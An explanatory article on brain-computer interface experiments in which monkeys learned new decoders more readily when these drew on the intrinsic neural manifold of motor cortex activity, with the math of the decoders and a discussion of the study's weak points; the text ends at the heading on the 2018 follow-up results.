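# Brain-computer interface evidence that learning is constrained to an intrinsic neural manifold

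## Population activity, decoders and the intrinsic manifold

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity directly into the movement of a cursor or device. Engineers develop BCIs chiefly for people with paralysis or limb loss, but neuroscientists also use them to study learning. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University described an experiment in which two monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of their motor cortex while the experimenters changed the rule that converted this activity into cursor movement. The monkeys learned a new rule within hours when it drew on patterns in which the recorded neurons already varied together, and mostly failed when it did not. The researchers called the space of those patterns the intrinsic manifold and argued that it limits what an animal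 can learn quickly.

### From electrodes to a point in neural space

The recordings come from primary motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface. Many of its neurons connect directly to the spinal cord, where other neurons drive the muscles. Sadtler (2014) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Neural Basis of Learning Using Brain-Computer Interfaces*, that primary motor cortex sends more fibres to the spinal cord than any other area.

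Surgeons implanted a grid of 96 fine electrodes in the part of this strip that serves the upper arm. Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage, and each electrode picks up spikes from the cells near its tip. To count them, the group measured the typical size of the voltage on each electrode while the monkey sat calmly in a dark room, set a threshold at three times that size, and counted every crossing as one spike. The spikes counted on one electrode make up a neural unit, which may reflect one neuron or several because this method does not identify which cell fired. After the group dropped electrodes with short circuits or signals that did not look like spikes, 85 to 91 units remained each day.

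Many laboratories also sort the spikes by shape to assign each to a single cell. For questions about a whole population, this often changes little. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) note in their review of population methods, *The geometry of cognition*, that unsorted activity can often recover much the same population dynamics as sorted cells.

The group counted each unit's spikes in 45-millisecond bins, then rescaled each unit's counts to the same average and spread so that busy and quiet units were on one scale. With 90 units, each bin gives 90 numbers. These are the coordinates of a single point in neural space, which has one axis per recorded unit, and the point represents the activity of the whole population in that bin. A one-second cursor movement is then a path through about 22 points. Distances, angles and planes follow the same arithmetic in 90 dimensions as in three, so there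 is no need to picture the space.

### Why the points fill only part of the space

The neurons are connected in a network, so the points don't scatter in all 90 directions as they would if every unit fired independently. Sadtler and colleagues illustrate this with a toy circuit of three neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 receive a common input, so their firing rates rise and fall together. Neuron 1 also indirectly inhibits neuron 2, so when one fires more, the other tends to fire less. When the three rates are plotted on three axes, the points lie near a plane. Some regions of the space, such as the one where neuron 1's rate is high and neuron 3's is low, stay nearly empty.

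Real motor cortex shows such coupling even at much finer time scales. *Synchrony between cortical neurons during operant conditioning* (1985) reports that in 84 of 125 pairs of neurons in monkey motor cortex, the two cells fired within a millisecond of each other more often than chance would explain. This was true whether or not the slower changes in their firing rates matched. Synchrony is therefore distinct from shared changes in firing rate, and the intrinsic manifold concerns only the latter.

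To find the sheet in a space with 90 axes, the group used factor analysis, which splits each unit's variability into a part shared with other units and a private part. It models the shared part as a weighted sum of a small number of hidden factors (ten in these experiments) and assumes that the private parts are unrelated across units. Each factor can affect many units, with different strengths and in opposite directions. The ten factors therefore have to account for every correlation among the 4,005 pairs of units. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded counts as probable as possible under the model. The group ran the analysis each morning on roughly 1,400 bins from a short opening block of trials.

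When the private parts are zero, the points given by all possible values of the ten factors form a flat, ten-dimensional subspace of neural space called the intrinsic manifold. Each factor is one coordinate within it. Actual activity lies near this subspace but not exactly in it, because the private parts move the point slightly off it in every bin. Principal component analysis, the more common method, finds the directions of greatest total variability and does not separate shared from private variability.

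The private part also includes any signal that one recorded unit shares with unrecorded neurons, even a thousand of them, but with no other recorded unit. The manifold therefore describes the sample, and treating it as a property of the circuit requires assuming that the main patterns in the sample reflect how the network is wired. Sadtler and colleagues make that assumption openly, using the word "presumably".

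In mathematics a manifold may curve, like the surface of a ball, but factor analysis can only return a flat subspace, whatever the true shape of the cloud. Bayones and colleagues would use "subspace" for anything found by a linear method. They reserve "manifold" for structure that reappears across sessions or animals, has a shape that a flat projection misses, and demonstrably constrains what the population does. The first two criteria are descriptive, while the third is a causal claim and is the one that a BCI experiment can test.

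The choice of ten dimensions also calls for caution. The group fixed the number in advance for consistency and checked afterwards how many dimensions each day's data supported. The estimates ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged close to ten. Such estimates grow with the amount of data and also depend on the number of units and how varied the task is. Moving a cursor to one of eight targets is a simple task, so ten dimensions are probably too few to describe all the activity the circuit can produce. However, the top few dimensions hold most of the shared variability, so the exact choice matters less.

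Recording alone cannot show why some patterns of population activity never appear. The network may be unable to produce them, or the animal may never have had a use for them. An experimenter can try to distinguish these possibilities by rewarding the animal for producing a missing pattern.

### What a decoder does, and why it helps

The decoder is the experimenter-set rule that turns neural activity into cursor velocity, which the papers also call the BCI mapping. In the linear form that Sadtler describes in his thesis, the velocity at each step depends mainly on the velocity one step earlier, which keeps the motion smooth, and on the current spike counts. Each unit has two fixed weights, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical, which together form a vector giving the contribution of a single spike. The spike counts' total contribution to the velocity is the sum of these vectors,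 each multiplied by its unit's spike count.

Two sets of weights over 90 units define two directions in neural space, which together make up the control space. Changes in activity along these directions change the cursor's velocity, while changes along the 88 directions at right angles to them have no effect on it. Many different activity patterns therefore produce the same movement, so an animal has many possible ways to control the cursor with a new decoder.

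The first decoder of the day must be intuitive, meaning that the monkey can use it well immediately. One way to fit such a decoder is to show the monkey a cursor moving by itself to each target, record the neural activity this evokes, and choose weights so that the activity for each target would have moved the cursor there. The monkey then controls the cursor in a closed loop, watching it move, changing its neural activity, and seeing the result.

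When a person or animal learns to move an arm, by contrast, the brain controls the arm through far more neurons than anyone can record, by way of several motor areas, the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Researchers also disagree about what motor cortex neurons encode. Some studies tie their firing to the direction of the hand, others to its acceleration, to the speed at which joints turn, or to muscle activity. Sadtler describes how this complicates studies of learning. When monkeys learned to reach while a device pushed on the arm, some neurons changed their preferred direction (the direction of movement for which a neuron fires most) and changed back when the push stopped. Others kept the change, and a third group changed only after the push stopped. Later work attributed part of such shifts to random drift. Nobody could say which changes improved the reaches, because nobody knew how any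 one neuron's firing moved the arm.

With a BCI, the experimenter can calculate how neural activity moves the cursor, because the array records every unit that drives it and the weight of each unit is known. The experimenter can also change the rule that maps activity to movement between trials, which is impossible with the spinal cord, and can choose a new rule that requires a particular pattern of activity for success.

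This certainty covers only the path from the recorded units to the cursor, not the rest of the brain upstream of those units. Ganguly, Wallis and Carmena (2011), in *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control*, therefore distinguish the "direct" neurons that feed the device from the larger network around them, about which much less was known. With a BCI, researchers can observe what the direct units did, but they must infer how the animal produced that activity.

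### What earlier experiments suggested

Work on the voluntary control of neurons goes back to *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (Fetz, 1969). Fetz recorded single cells in the motor cortex of awake monkeys and delivered a food pellet when a cell fired at a high rate, usually with a sound or a light as feedback. After several training sessions the monkeys could raise the activity of newly found cells by 50 to 500 percent.

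The control was fairly specific. Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, found a cell whose firing accompanied activity in particular arm muscles under several conditions, and showed that rewards could dissociate the cell's firing from the muscle activity. In a further experiment, reviewed in *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers*, a monkey learned to control two neighbouring cells differentially. These results encouraged the view that motor cortex will produce more or less any activity that earns a reward.

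Rewarding a monkey for the activity of one cell is weak evidence about populations, though, because the reward constrains only one axis of neural space. Any natural pattern in which that cell is active will earn the pellet, so the monkey could succeed without producing a new combination of activity.

Studies using BCIs with more units addressed the question more directly. In *Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm*, Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues (2008) changed the decoder and tracked how individual neurons adjusted their firing. According to Sadtler's thesis, they considered three ways a monkey might compensate: aiming at an imaginary target displaced from the real one, changing the tuning of individual neurons, or remapping the activity of the whole population. They found some evidence for each. Aiming elsewhere requires the least change,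 since the monkey can intend a different movement and use activity patterns it already has. Sadtler and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that, within a few hours, animals seem to have difficulty retuning only the units whose weights have changed.

The strongest case for open-ended learning came from a Berkeley study, *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009). Ganguly and Carmena noticed that earlier studies had recalibrated the decoder every day and recorded a somewhat different set of neurons each time, so the animals faced a new problem each day. They kept the decoder and the neurons constant. In two monkeys they found small groups of cells, 15 in one animal and 10 in the other, that they could follow from day to day, and they fitted a decoder once, on the first day, from the monkey's own arm movements. The experiment with 15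 cells ran for 19 days. Accuracy rose and levelled off after day 8, and by then the monkey performed well from the first minutes of a session. The cells' preferred directions also stabilized, with 14 of the 15 showing no significant change over the later days. When the experimenters disconnected three cells at random, accuracy fell by more than half, which suggests that the monkey relied on the whole group.

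They then shuffled the decoder for a new set of 41 neurons in one of the monkeys by reassigning the weights among the cells. The shuffled decoder could no longer predict the position of the arm, but the monkey still learned to use it.

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on the Berkeley paper, finds the behavioural results very convincing but the account of the neurons less convincing. A cell's preferred direction under a BCI depends heavily on the weights the experimenter assigns it and its correlations with other cells, so it can shift even if the cell's firing is meaningless. He also thinks the monkeys may have pressed against their arm restraints in different directions, in which case they were using an old skill to control the BCI. Neither objection affects the main point, that an animal can master an arbitrary decoder with enough days of practice.

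By about 2013, it was reasonable to suspect that a monkey could learn most decoders, perhaps all of them. This would be useful in practice, because a patient who could learn any decoder would not need a technician to calibrate one. However, a 2013 experiment by Hwang and colleagues, summarised by Sadtler, provided some evidence against this. They trained monkeys to select targets by modulating two neurons differentially, and the pair's combined activity stayed consistent with patterns that those neurons displayed naturally.

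None of these studies had sorted decoders by whether they required patterns that the population already produced, so nobody had measured whether the shuffled decoder needed new combinations of activity or could work with the old ones. Success after days of practice was also little evidence of what an animal could learn in a few hours. It was still unclear whether a monkey, given a few hours of rewarded practice, could produce any pattern of activity that its neurons could physically fire, or only the patterns that their existing connections already favoured.

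## The 2014 experiment with monkeys

To find out which it was, Sadtler and colleagues gave monkeys two kinds of changed decoder. A within-manifold perturbation keeps the decoder's control space inside the intrinsic manifold, so an animal can regain control by associating familiar activity patterns with new cursor movements. An outside-manifold perturbation moves the control space off the manifold, so full control requires the recorded units to vary together in ways they normally don't. Both made the monkeys worse at controlling the cursor at first. The researchers predicted that, in a single session, the animals would recover more of their skill with the within-manifold decoders.

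### A day's session

The subjects were two male rhesus macaques, aged seven and eight, called J and L. Every trial began with the cursor in the centre of the screen and one of eight possible targets on a circle around it. The circle's radius was 150 millimetres for monkey J and 125 for monkey L. The cursor was frozen for the first 300 milliseconds, and the monkey then had 7.5 seconds to steer it to the target for a juice reward. If he ran out of time, he got no juice and waited 1.5 seconds for the next trial.

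Each day began with about 80 calibration trials, which the group used to estimate the intrinsic manifold and fit the intuitive decoder. On some days monkey J used the previous day's decoder in these trials. On others he watched the cursor move to each target by itself, a method the group added because they worried that habits might carry over from one day to the next.

Neither method suited monkey L. His electrodes were newer, his signals changed more from day to day, and watching the cursor did not produce a decoder he could use well, so the group built his decoder in stages. He first watched 16 trials, which produced a rough decoder. He then steered with it while the computer cancelled all sideways movement, so the cursor could only move along the line to the target. After eight such trials, the group refitted the decoder and let an eighth of the sideways movement through. They kept refitting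 the decoder and allowing more sideways movement until he had full control.

Three blocks of trials followed. In the baseline block, the monkeys used the intuitive decoder for 400 trials (J) or 250 (L). They hit almost every target, usually in 0.8 to 1 second. The researchers then switched to the changed decoder without a pause or a cue and kept it for 600 trials (J) or 400 (L). In the final block, called the washout, the researchers restored the intuitive decoder for 200 trials. For monkey L, a computer had randomly set the order of the two kinds of perturbation in advance. For monkey J, the researchers often alternated them from day to day.

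### A decoder in two steps

The group built a linear decoder that first converts the units' spike counts into the ten factors and then converts the factors into velocity, rather than converting spike counts directly into velocity as an ordinary linear decoder does. This let them alter each of the two steps separately.

The conversion into factors uses the factor-analysis model fitted that morning. In symbols, the model is:

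z ~ N(0, I)

u given z ~ N(Λz, Ψ)

Here u is the list of rescaled spike counts in one bin, and z is the list of ten factors. The first line means that each factor varies around zero with a variance of one, independently of the others. Λ has one row per unit and one column per factor, and its entries give how strongly each factor drives each unit. Ψ contains the private variability of each unit. The ten columns of Λ span the intrinsic manifold.

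The model runs from factors to spike counts, and the decoder needs the reverse. Given the counts, the best estimate of the factors is Bu, where

B = Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹

This amounts to ten weighted sums of the spike counts, with less weight given to units that have more private variability. Because of this weighting, the intuitive decoder is guaranteed to lie exactly inside the manifold only when all units have the same private variability, although Sadtler and colleagues describe it as lying inside by construction. The approximation has little effect on the comparison, since the intuitive decoder and all its within-manifold versions use the same ten sums.

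A Kalman filter then turns the factors into velocity. This is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the new velocity from the previous one, works out which factor values would normally accompany that velocity, and corrects the prediction in proportion to the mismatch with the factors actually estimated. The size of the correction, called the gain and written K, settles to a constant, so the whole decoder reduces to one linear rule:

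vₜ = M₁vₜ₋₁ + M₂uₜ, with M₂ = K S B

The vector v holds the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, and S rescales the ten factors so that they all have the same spread. M₁ was close to the identity matrix, so the cursor kept most of its velocity from one step to the next and the neural activity changed it slightly. The two rows of M₂ span the control space.

Fitting the filter requires knowing what cursor velocity the monkey wanted at each moment, which nobody can measure. The group assumed that he always wanted to move the cursor straight toward the target.

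In his thesis, Sadtler found that the monkey could use a decoder with a ten-number bottleneck as well as an ordinary one, so the bottleneck did not give the experiment an artificially poor baseline. Control improved as he added factors to the bottleneck and then levelled off.

### Shuffling factors and shuffling units

The group made a within-manifold perturbation by shuffling the ten factors after estimating them and before passing them to the Kalman filter:

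M₂ = K P S B, where P shuffles the 10 factors

P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the pattern for factor 3 used to push the cursor right and the pattern for factor 7 pushed it up. If P swaps them, the factor 3 pattern now pushes the cursor up. Each unit still contributes to the same factors, so the natural patterns still drive the cursor, but in different directions.

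For an outside-manifold perturbation, they shuffled the units before estimating the factors:

M₂ = K S B P, where P shuffles the 85 to 91 units

For example, the decoder now treats the spikes of unit 12 as if they came from unit 40. Each estimated factor therefore combines units whose firing rates do not naturally rise and fall together. The mapping from factors to velocity stays the same.

Shuffling could have made the task unfairly hard by giving a unit with a low firing rate the role of one with a high rate, which would require it to fire at a rate it never reaches. The group had rescaled all the spike counts and factors partly to prevent this. Sadtler also notes that they shuffled the factors as the algorithm returned them, unordered and roughly equal in strength. Factor analysis can also describe the same manifold with axes ranked by how much shared variability they capture. If the group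 had swapped a top-ranked axis with a bottom-ranked one, a pattern that barely varies would have controlled the cursor, and the resulting within-manifold decoder might have been very hard to use.

A case with three units and a cursor that moves along a line makes the geometry easier to follow. Units 1 and 3 always rise and fall together, while unit 2 varies separately. The manifold is then a plane spanned by two factors:

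f₁ = (1, 0, 1)/√2 and f₂ = (0, 1, 0)

The intuitive decoder reads f₁, so it adds the activity of units 1 and 3 and divides by √2. Swapping the factors gives a within-manifold decoder that reads f₂, the activity of unit 2. The animal has to learn to use unit 2 in place of units 1 and 3, but it can already vary unit 2 freely.

Swapping units 2 and 3 in the intuitive decoder instead gives (1, 1, 0)/√2, which adds units 1 and 2. This direction is near the plane but not in it. Its components along f₁ and f₂ are 1/2 and 1/√2, and their squares sum to 0.75, so 0.75 of its squared length lies in the manifold. An animal limited to its natural patterns could move this cursor well enough by raising the activity of all three units together.

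A decoder that reads (1, 0, −1)/√2 responds only to the difference between units 1 and 3, which is always zero in natural patterns. Its components along f₁ and f₂ are both zero, so no natural pattern, however strong, will move the cursor.

"Outside" is therefore a matter of degree. If 0.75 of a decoder's squared length lies in the manifold, the best natural pattern must be about 1.15 times as strong as before to give the same speed (one divided by the square root of 0.75). If the share is 0.04, the pattern must be five times as strong. Sadtler and colleagues sorted their decoders into two classes and did not report the share for each one. In a space of 90 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction has on average 10/90 of its squared length inside a given ten-dimensional subspace. The experiment's outside-manifold decoders probably kept more than that, because of how the group selected them.

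### Choosing a decoder of suitable difficulty

Most shuffles would have been useless because the monkey would either hardly notice the change or lose control of the cursor entirely. The group therefore screened a very large number of shuffles each day.

Ten factors can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways, and the computer checked all of them. Ninety units can be shuffled in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways, which is far too many to check. For monkey J, the researchers shuffled only the units whose activity varied most with the target, 39 on average, and drew six million shuffles at random. For monkey L, they divided the most active units into ten equal groups, left the remaining units alone, and shuffled whole groups. This reduced the number of outside-manifold candidates to the same 3,628,800.

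For each candidate, the group estimated how the cursor would move if the monkey's neural activity stayed the same. They took the average activity for each of the eight targets during the first 200 baseline trials (150 for monkey L) and multiplied it by the candidate's M₂. This gave a predicted velocity for each target, which they compared with the velocity that the same activity produced under the intuitive decoder.

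A candidate passed only if the errors in all eight predicted directions fell within a set range, on average about 20 to 44 degrees. The predicted speeds also had to fall within a range, on average 0.7 to 5.5 millimetres per second. These speeds are low because they include only the push from a single time step, whereas the real cursor built up velocity over many steps. The group arbitrarily picked one of the candidates that passed.

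Because of this screening, the experiment didn't test decoders completely outside the manifold. A decoder like (1, 0, −1)/√2 would have failed the speed test, since the monkey's usual activity would not have moved the cursor. The monkeys' existing patterns could partly drive the outside-manifold decoders they were given, so the experiment compared decoders inside the manifold with decoders partly outside it. Decoders completely outside it would presumably have been even harder.

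Sadtler also measured how much monkey J's baseline activity varied along the control spaces used later in the session. It varied more along the within-manifold spaces than the outside-manifold ones, which follows from the definition of the manifold. As a result, the monkey's ordinary activity had less effect on the cursor with an outside-manifold decoder.

### The learning score

The group tracked the percentage of targets hit and the average time taken to reach them. To combine the two into one number per session, they first put both on a common scale. They cut each session into bins of 50 trials and expressed each bin's success rate and time as a number of standard deviations above or below that monkey's average. Each bin is then a point whose coordinates are success rate and time, and good performance means a high success rate and a short time.

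Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monkey's baseline performance is (1, −1) and that it falls to (−1, 1) in the first bin with the new decoder. A full recovery would be the arrow from the second point to the first, which is (2, −2). In a later bin the monkey reaches (0.2, −0.4), so his actual progress from the low point is the arrow (1.2, −1.4). The score is the part of this progress that points towards full recovery, as a fraction of the full arrow:

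(1.2 × 2 + 1.4 × 2) / (2² + 2²) = 5.2 / 8 = 0.65

A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means a return to baseline, so a monkey with a score of 0.65 has regained 65 percent of the performance he lost. In practice, the monkeys never did better with a changed decoder than with the intuitive one.

Each session's score is the score of its best bin. This tends to overstate learning, because performance fluctuates and the best of several bins (twelve in monkey J's full block, eight in monkey L's) will usually look better than the first even if the animal has learned nothing. The group scored both kinds of decoder this way, so the bias should raise both sets of scores without creating a gap between them. The group also analysed success rate and time separately, without rescaling, and found differences in the same direction.

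### What the monkeys learned

The monkeys typically regained good control of the cursor with within-manifold decoders, but with outside-manifold decoders they mostly stayed about as bad as they were at the start. The table gives the comparisons for each animal, and the difference was in the predicted direction in every row.

| Within-manifold against outside-manifold | Monkey J | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|
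| Sessions analysed | 28 against 39 | 14 against 15 |
| Learning score | P < 10⁻⁶ | P < 10⁻³ |
| Improvement in success rate | P < 10⁻³ | P = 0.088 |
| Improvement in time to target | P < 10⁻⁴ | P = 0.0014 |
| After-effect in the washout | P < 10⁻³ | not significant |

The after-effect is a useful check because it does not depend on how well the monkey performed with the changed decoder. An animal that has adapted to a new decoder should make mistakes when the old one returns. The monkeys' performance dropped temporarily when the intuitive decoder came back after within-manifold sessions. It did not drop after outside-manifold sessions, which suggests that the monkeys had changed little about how they controlled the cursor.

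Sadtler also analyzed the eight targets separately. For each target, he calculated the angle in neural space between the activity the monkey had used at baseline and the nearest activity that would work with the new decoder. In the first five trials to each target, performance was worse for targets with larger angles, under both kinds of decoder. By the last five trials of a within-manifold block, performance had recovered most for the targets where it had dropped most. Under outside-manifold decoders, it had barely improved for any target. The recovery was therefore specific to what the new decoder had disrupted, which is hard to explain by a general increase in effort or attention.

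The gap between the two kinds of decoder was present from the earliest sessions, and neither monkey became better at learning changed decoders over the weeks and months of the study. Because the monkeys used a long series of different decoders, this finding doesn't show what happens when an animal practises the same outside-manifold decoder day after day, which later experiments examined.

### Five other explanations

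The two kinds of decoder could have differed in some way unrelated to the manifold. Sadtler and colleagues considered five possibilities.

The outside-manifold decoders did not appear to be harder from the start. The drop in performance in the first 50 trials after the switch did not differ significantly between the two kinds of decoder in either monkey. This drop is the length of the full-recovery arrow in the learning score.

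The within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders also did not differ significantly in how far the new control space was from the old one, which could have affected how widely the monkey had to search for it. This distance is the angle between the two planes, and in the real sessions the average angles were mostly between 40 and 80 degrees. In the three-unit example, the intuitive decoder is at 90 degrees to the within-manifold decoder and only 60 degrees to the outside-manifold one, so a decoder can be nearby and still be outside the manifold. The angles in the real sessions also rule out the possibility that the changed decoders merely rotated the picture on the screen. A rotation mixes horizontal and vertical velocity but leaves the control plane where it was, so the angle would have been zero.

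Perhaps individual units had to change more. To test this, the group calculated the smallest change in activity that would restore the old cursor velocity for each target. If u is the old activity, M₂ the intuitive decoder's matrix and M the changed one, the required activity is

u′ = u + Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹(M₂ − M)u

They then worked out how far each unit's preferred direction would have to turn to produce this activity. The average turn did not differ significantly between the two kinds of decoder.

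The three-unit example shows why a small change can be difficult. Suppose the monkey used to move the cursor at a speed of 1 with the pattern f₁, or about (0.71, 0, 0.71). For the within-manifold decoder, the smallest sufficient change is to add (0, 1, 0). The decoder that adds units 1 and 2 already produces half the speed from the old pattern, so adding (0.35, 0.35, 0), a change half as large, is enough. But the new pattern is (1.06, 0.35, 0.71), in which units 1 and 3 are no longer equal. The animal can't make this smaller change if the circuit keeps those two units equal.

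The fourth possibility is that outside-manifold decoders gave the monkey more options to search through. Within-manifold shuffles altered the decoder in only ten dimensions of neural space. For monkey J, outside-manifold shuffles altered it in as many dimensions as there were shuffled units, 39 on average. Searching more dimensions could take longer, which would look like a failure to learn. The experimenters therefore shuffled monkey L's units in ten groups, which made the two search spaces the same size. He still learned the within-manifold decoders better.

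Finally, the monkeys could have been moving their arms to control the cursor, and this might have worked better with one kind of decoder. The group had restrained the arms only loosely and tracked the hand with a light-emitting marker. With either kind of decoder, the hand hardly moved compared with an ordinary reaching task, and it never came close to the limits of the restraints. These monkeys were therefore unlikely to have been pressing against the restraints, which Lebedev suspected the Berkeley animals of doing. But the marker could not detect a monkey tensing opposing muscles while keeping still.

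Three of these checks rely on finding no significant difference. The six P values, for three measures in two monkeys, ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. With only 14 and 15 sessions, as for monkey L, such a test can easily miss a moderate difference, so the checks make the alternative explanations less plausible but don't rule them out. However, any missed difference in starting difficulty or angle would have had to produce a very large gap in learning, and these measures were only weakly and inconsistently related to learning.

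Within each class of decoder, monkey J learned more in sessions where his performance had initially dropped further. Monkey L learned less in such sessions, but only with outside-manifold decoders. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that difficulty motivated monkey J and frustrated monkey L. Larger angles between the control planes were associated with less learning in monkey L but not in monkey J. How far the units' preferred directions had to rotate did not predict learning in either animal, so analyzing the units one at a time would not have revealed what made a decoder learnable.

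### Whether ten dimensions was the right number

The boundary between "within" and "outside" depends on how many factors the model has. To check the choice of ten, the group fitted models with 2 to 30 factors to three quarters of each day's calibration data and tested how well each predicted the remaining quarter. On 78 of 88 days, the ten-factor model was within one standard error of the best model, and on the other days it was within two.

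An error in the estimate of ten dimensions would probably have made the result look weaker by narrowing the gap between within-manifold and outside-manifold scores. If the true manifold had fewer dimensions, some of the decoders labelled "within" were actually outside it and should have been hard to learn, which would have lowered the within-manifold scores. If it had more, some of the "outside" decoders were actually inside it, which would have raised the outside-manifold scores. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that an underestimate may explain why the monkeys readily learned a few of the "outside" decoders.

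Another reason is the partial overlap seen in the three-unit example. Even with a perfectly measured manifold, an outside-manifold decoder with a large share of its control space inside the manifold should be fairly learnable with natural patterns alone.

### Weak points

The study used two monkeys, J and L. The very small P values come from treating each session as a separate observation, so they show that the effect was reliable within each monkey, but not how much monkeys in general vary.

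The evidence from monkey L is also weaker than it appears from the main learning score. Neither his improvement in success rate nor his after-effects differed significantly between the two kinds of decoder. This matters because he was the only animal for whom the group equalised the search spaces. Monkey J's results were stronger, but the comparison was less well matched. The main learning score supports the manifold explanation in both animals, but for monkey L much of that support comes from the time he took to reach the targets.

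The group excluded any session in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the changed decoder. For monkey J, this removed 2 of 30 within-manifold sessions (7 percent) and 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions (19 percent). The unequal exclusions more likely reduced the measured difference in learning than created it. A monkey who stops working after a few dozen trials has probably not mastered the decoder, so including those sessions would probably have lowered the outside-manifold average.

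The session counts for monkey L are also slightly inconsistent. Sadtler and colleagues list 15 outside-manifold sessions in their methods section and exclude one, leaving 14, but their figures show 15. One session is unlikely to matter to a difference of this size.

Motivation is harder to rule out, because the group could match the two kinds of decoder for difficulty only at the start of the block. A monkey that improves earns more juice, which gives it a reason to keep trying, while one that doesn't improve may stop exploring. Some of the gap at the end of a session could reflect this difference in effort. But effort could not have started the gap, because the monkeys did about equally badly with both kinds of decoder in the first 50 trials.

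In the 2014 data, whether a decoder lay inside the manifold predicted learning well on average but not reliably for any single decoder. The monkeys learned some outside-manifold decoders well and some within-manifold ones poorly. The measures that the group tried explained only part of this variation, and did so differently for each animal. Later network simulations offer more detailed accounts.

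The experiment's other limit is its short duration. A successful trial lasted about a second and a half, including the freeze and the pause, and a failed one about nine seconds. If monkey J worked without breaks, his 600 trials took between roughly 15 minutes, if he hit every target quickly, and an hour and a half, if he missed them all. Failure to learn in this experiment means failure within that period. Sadtler and colleagues proposed that within-manifold learning uses the fast mechanisms behind everyday motor adaptation, while outside-manifold learning relies on the slower ones that people and animals use to acquire new skills. If so, several days of practice could make an outside-manifold decoder usable, though the manifold itself might have to grow or change orientation for that to happen.

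## What changes in the population during an hour or two of learning

The 2014 experiment showed that monkeys can learn a within-manifold decoder in one session, but not how their neural activity changed as a result. The cursor's movements can't reveal this, because many different changes in activity would improve control by the same amount. Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (*Learning by neural reassociation*, 2018) therefore analysed the neural recordings from monkeys J and L, along with recordings from a third monkey, N. They found that the animals kept producing much the same set of activity patterns and mainly changed which patterns they used for each movement.

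The analysis covers 48 sessions: 27 from monkey J, 11 from L and 10 from N. The group included a session only if the monkey's success rate and time to target had both improved significantly with the changed decoder, which excluded 5 of 53 sessions. The results therefore describe only successful learning with within-manifold decoders. For each session, the group compared the last 50 successful trials under the intuitive decoder with the successful trials from the monkey's best 50-trial run under the changed decoder.

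An activity pattern here means the values of the ten factors in one time bin. The group sorted the patterns into eight sets by the direction from the cursor to the target at that moment, which they again took as the monkey's intended movement. Each set forms a cloud of points in the manifold. The eight clouds together make up the repertoire, the full set of patterns the population produces across all intended movements.

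The manifold extends infinitely, like a plane, while the repertoire occupies a limited region within it. A monkey could therefore produce a new pattern without leaving the manifold, for example by raising one factor above its normal range. The group wanted to know whether monkeys do this when they learn.

### Three ways to regain control

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manifold has only two factors and the cursor moves along a line. In the monkey's repertoire, factor 1 ranges from −3 to 3 and factor 2 from −1 to 1. The intuitive decoder sets the cursor's velocity equal to factor 1, so the top speed is 3. The changed decoder uses factor 2 instead.

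The monkey could learn to produce new patterns in which factor 2 reaches 3, which would restore the old speed. Golub and colleagues call this realignment. It gives the best performance possible within each unit's normal firing range.

Under reassociation, the monkey reuses his old neural activity patterns. He moves the cursor right with patterns in which factor 2 is near 1 and left with those in which it is near −1, whatever movements he used them for before. The cursor goes where he wants, but its top speed is only 1.

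The group took a third hypothesis, rescaling, from studies of arm movement. When an experimenter changes how far a cursor travels for a given movement of the hand, people and monkeys learn to make larger or smaller movements. A monkey might adjust his neural activity in a similar way, one factor at a time. Each factor pushes the cursor with a certain horizontal and vertical velocity, and the length of this arrow measures the strength of the push. Under rescaling, the monkey multiplies his activity along factor i by

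fᵢ = ‖bᵢ‖ / ‖bᵢ′‖

where bᵢ is the factor's arrow under the intuitive decoder and bᵢ′ its arrow under the changed one. If the changed decoder triples a factor's push, activity along that factor should shrink to a third.

The hypotheses therefore predict different changes in the repertoire. Realignment should stretch it along the changed decoder's control space, where new patterns would move the cursor quickly. Rescaling should stretch it along the intuitive decoder's control space, because the factors that used to drive the cursor most strongly have usually lost influence and need more activity to compensate. Reassociation should leave the repertoire unchanged, with the monkey still slower than before.

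### From hypotheses to predicted activity

The group turned each hypothesis into a set of predicted patterns, using only the two decoders and the activity recorded before learning. They scored a pattern by how fast it would push the cursor towards the target:

progress = eᵀDz

Here z is the list of ten factors, D is the matrix the changed decoder uses to convert factors to velocity, and e is a unit vector pointing at the target. The decoder also adds a constant velocity, but this doesn't affect which pattern is best.

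For realignment, a computer searched for the average pattern μ that would make the most progress in each of the eight directions:

maximise eᵀDμ, subject to μ = Gū and ū_low ≤ ū ≤ ū_high

The list ū contains an average spike count for each unit, and G converts spike counts into factors. The limits are each unit's lowest and highest average spike counts across the eight directions before learning. Without these limits the problem would have no solution, because doubling a pattern doubles its push, so a stronger pattern would always be better.

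For reassociation, μ also had to be a weighted average of patterns from before learning. To allow as much choice as possible, the group re-sorted the old patterns by 120 directions, three degrees apart, and averaged each set. A mixture of these averages can never make more progress than the best one in it, so the solution is always the average pattern for a single old direction. For a target at the top of the screen, it might be the monkey's old activity for moving the cursor to the upper right. This is close to re-aiming, in which an animal intends a different movement from the one it wants, an idea developed in later network simulations.

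For rescaling, the computer multiplied the old patterns by the ratios fᵢ and then searched among weighted averages of the rescaled patterns, within the same limits on spike counts.

The group then simulated patterns around each average pattern, basing their spread on how much the real patterns varied before learning. They discarded any simulated pattern that would have required a unit to fire outside its observed range. All the predicted patterns therefore lie within the manifold and within each unit's observed range, so the firing limits of individual neurons are unlikely to be the reason if monkeys fail to realign.

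### What the monkeys did

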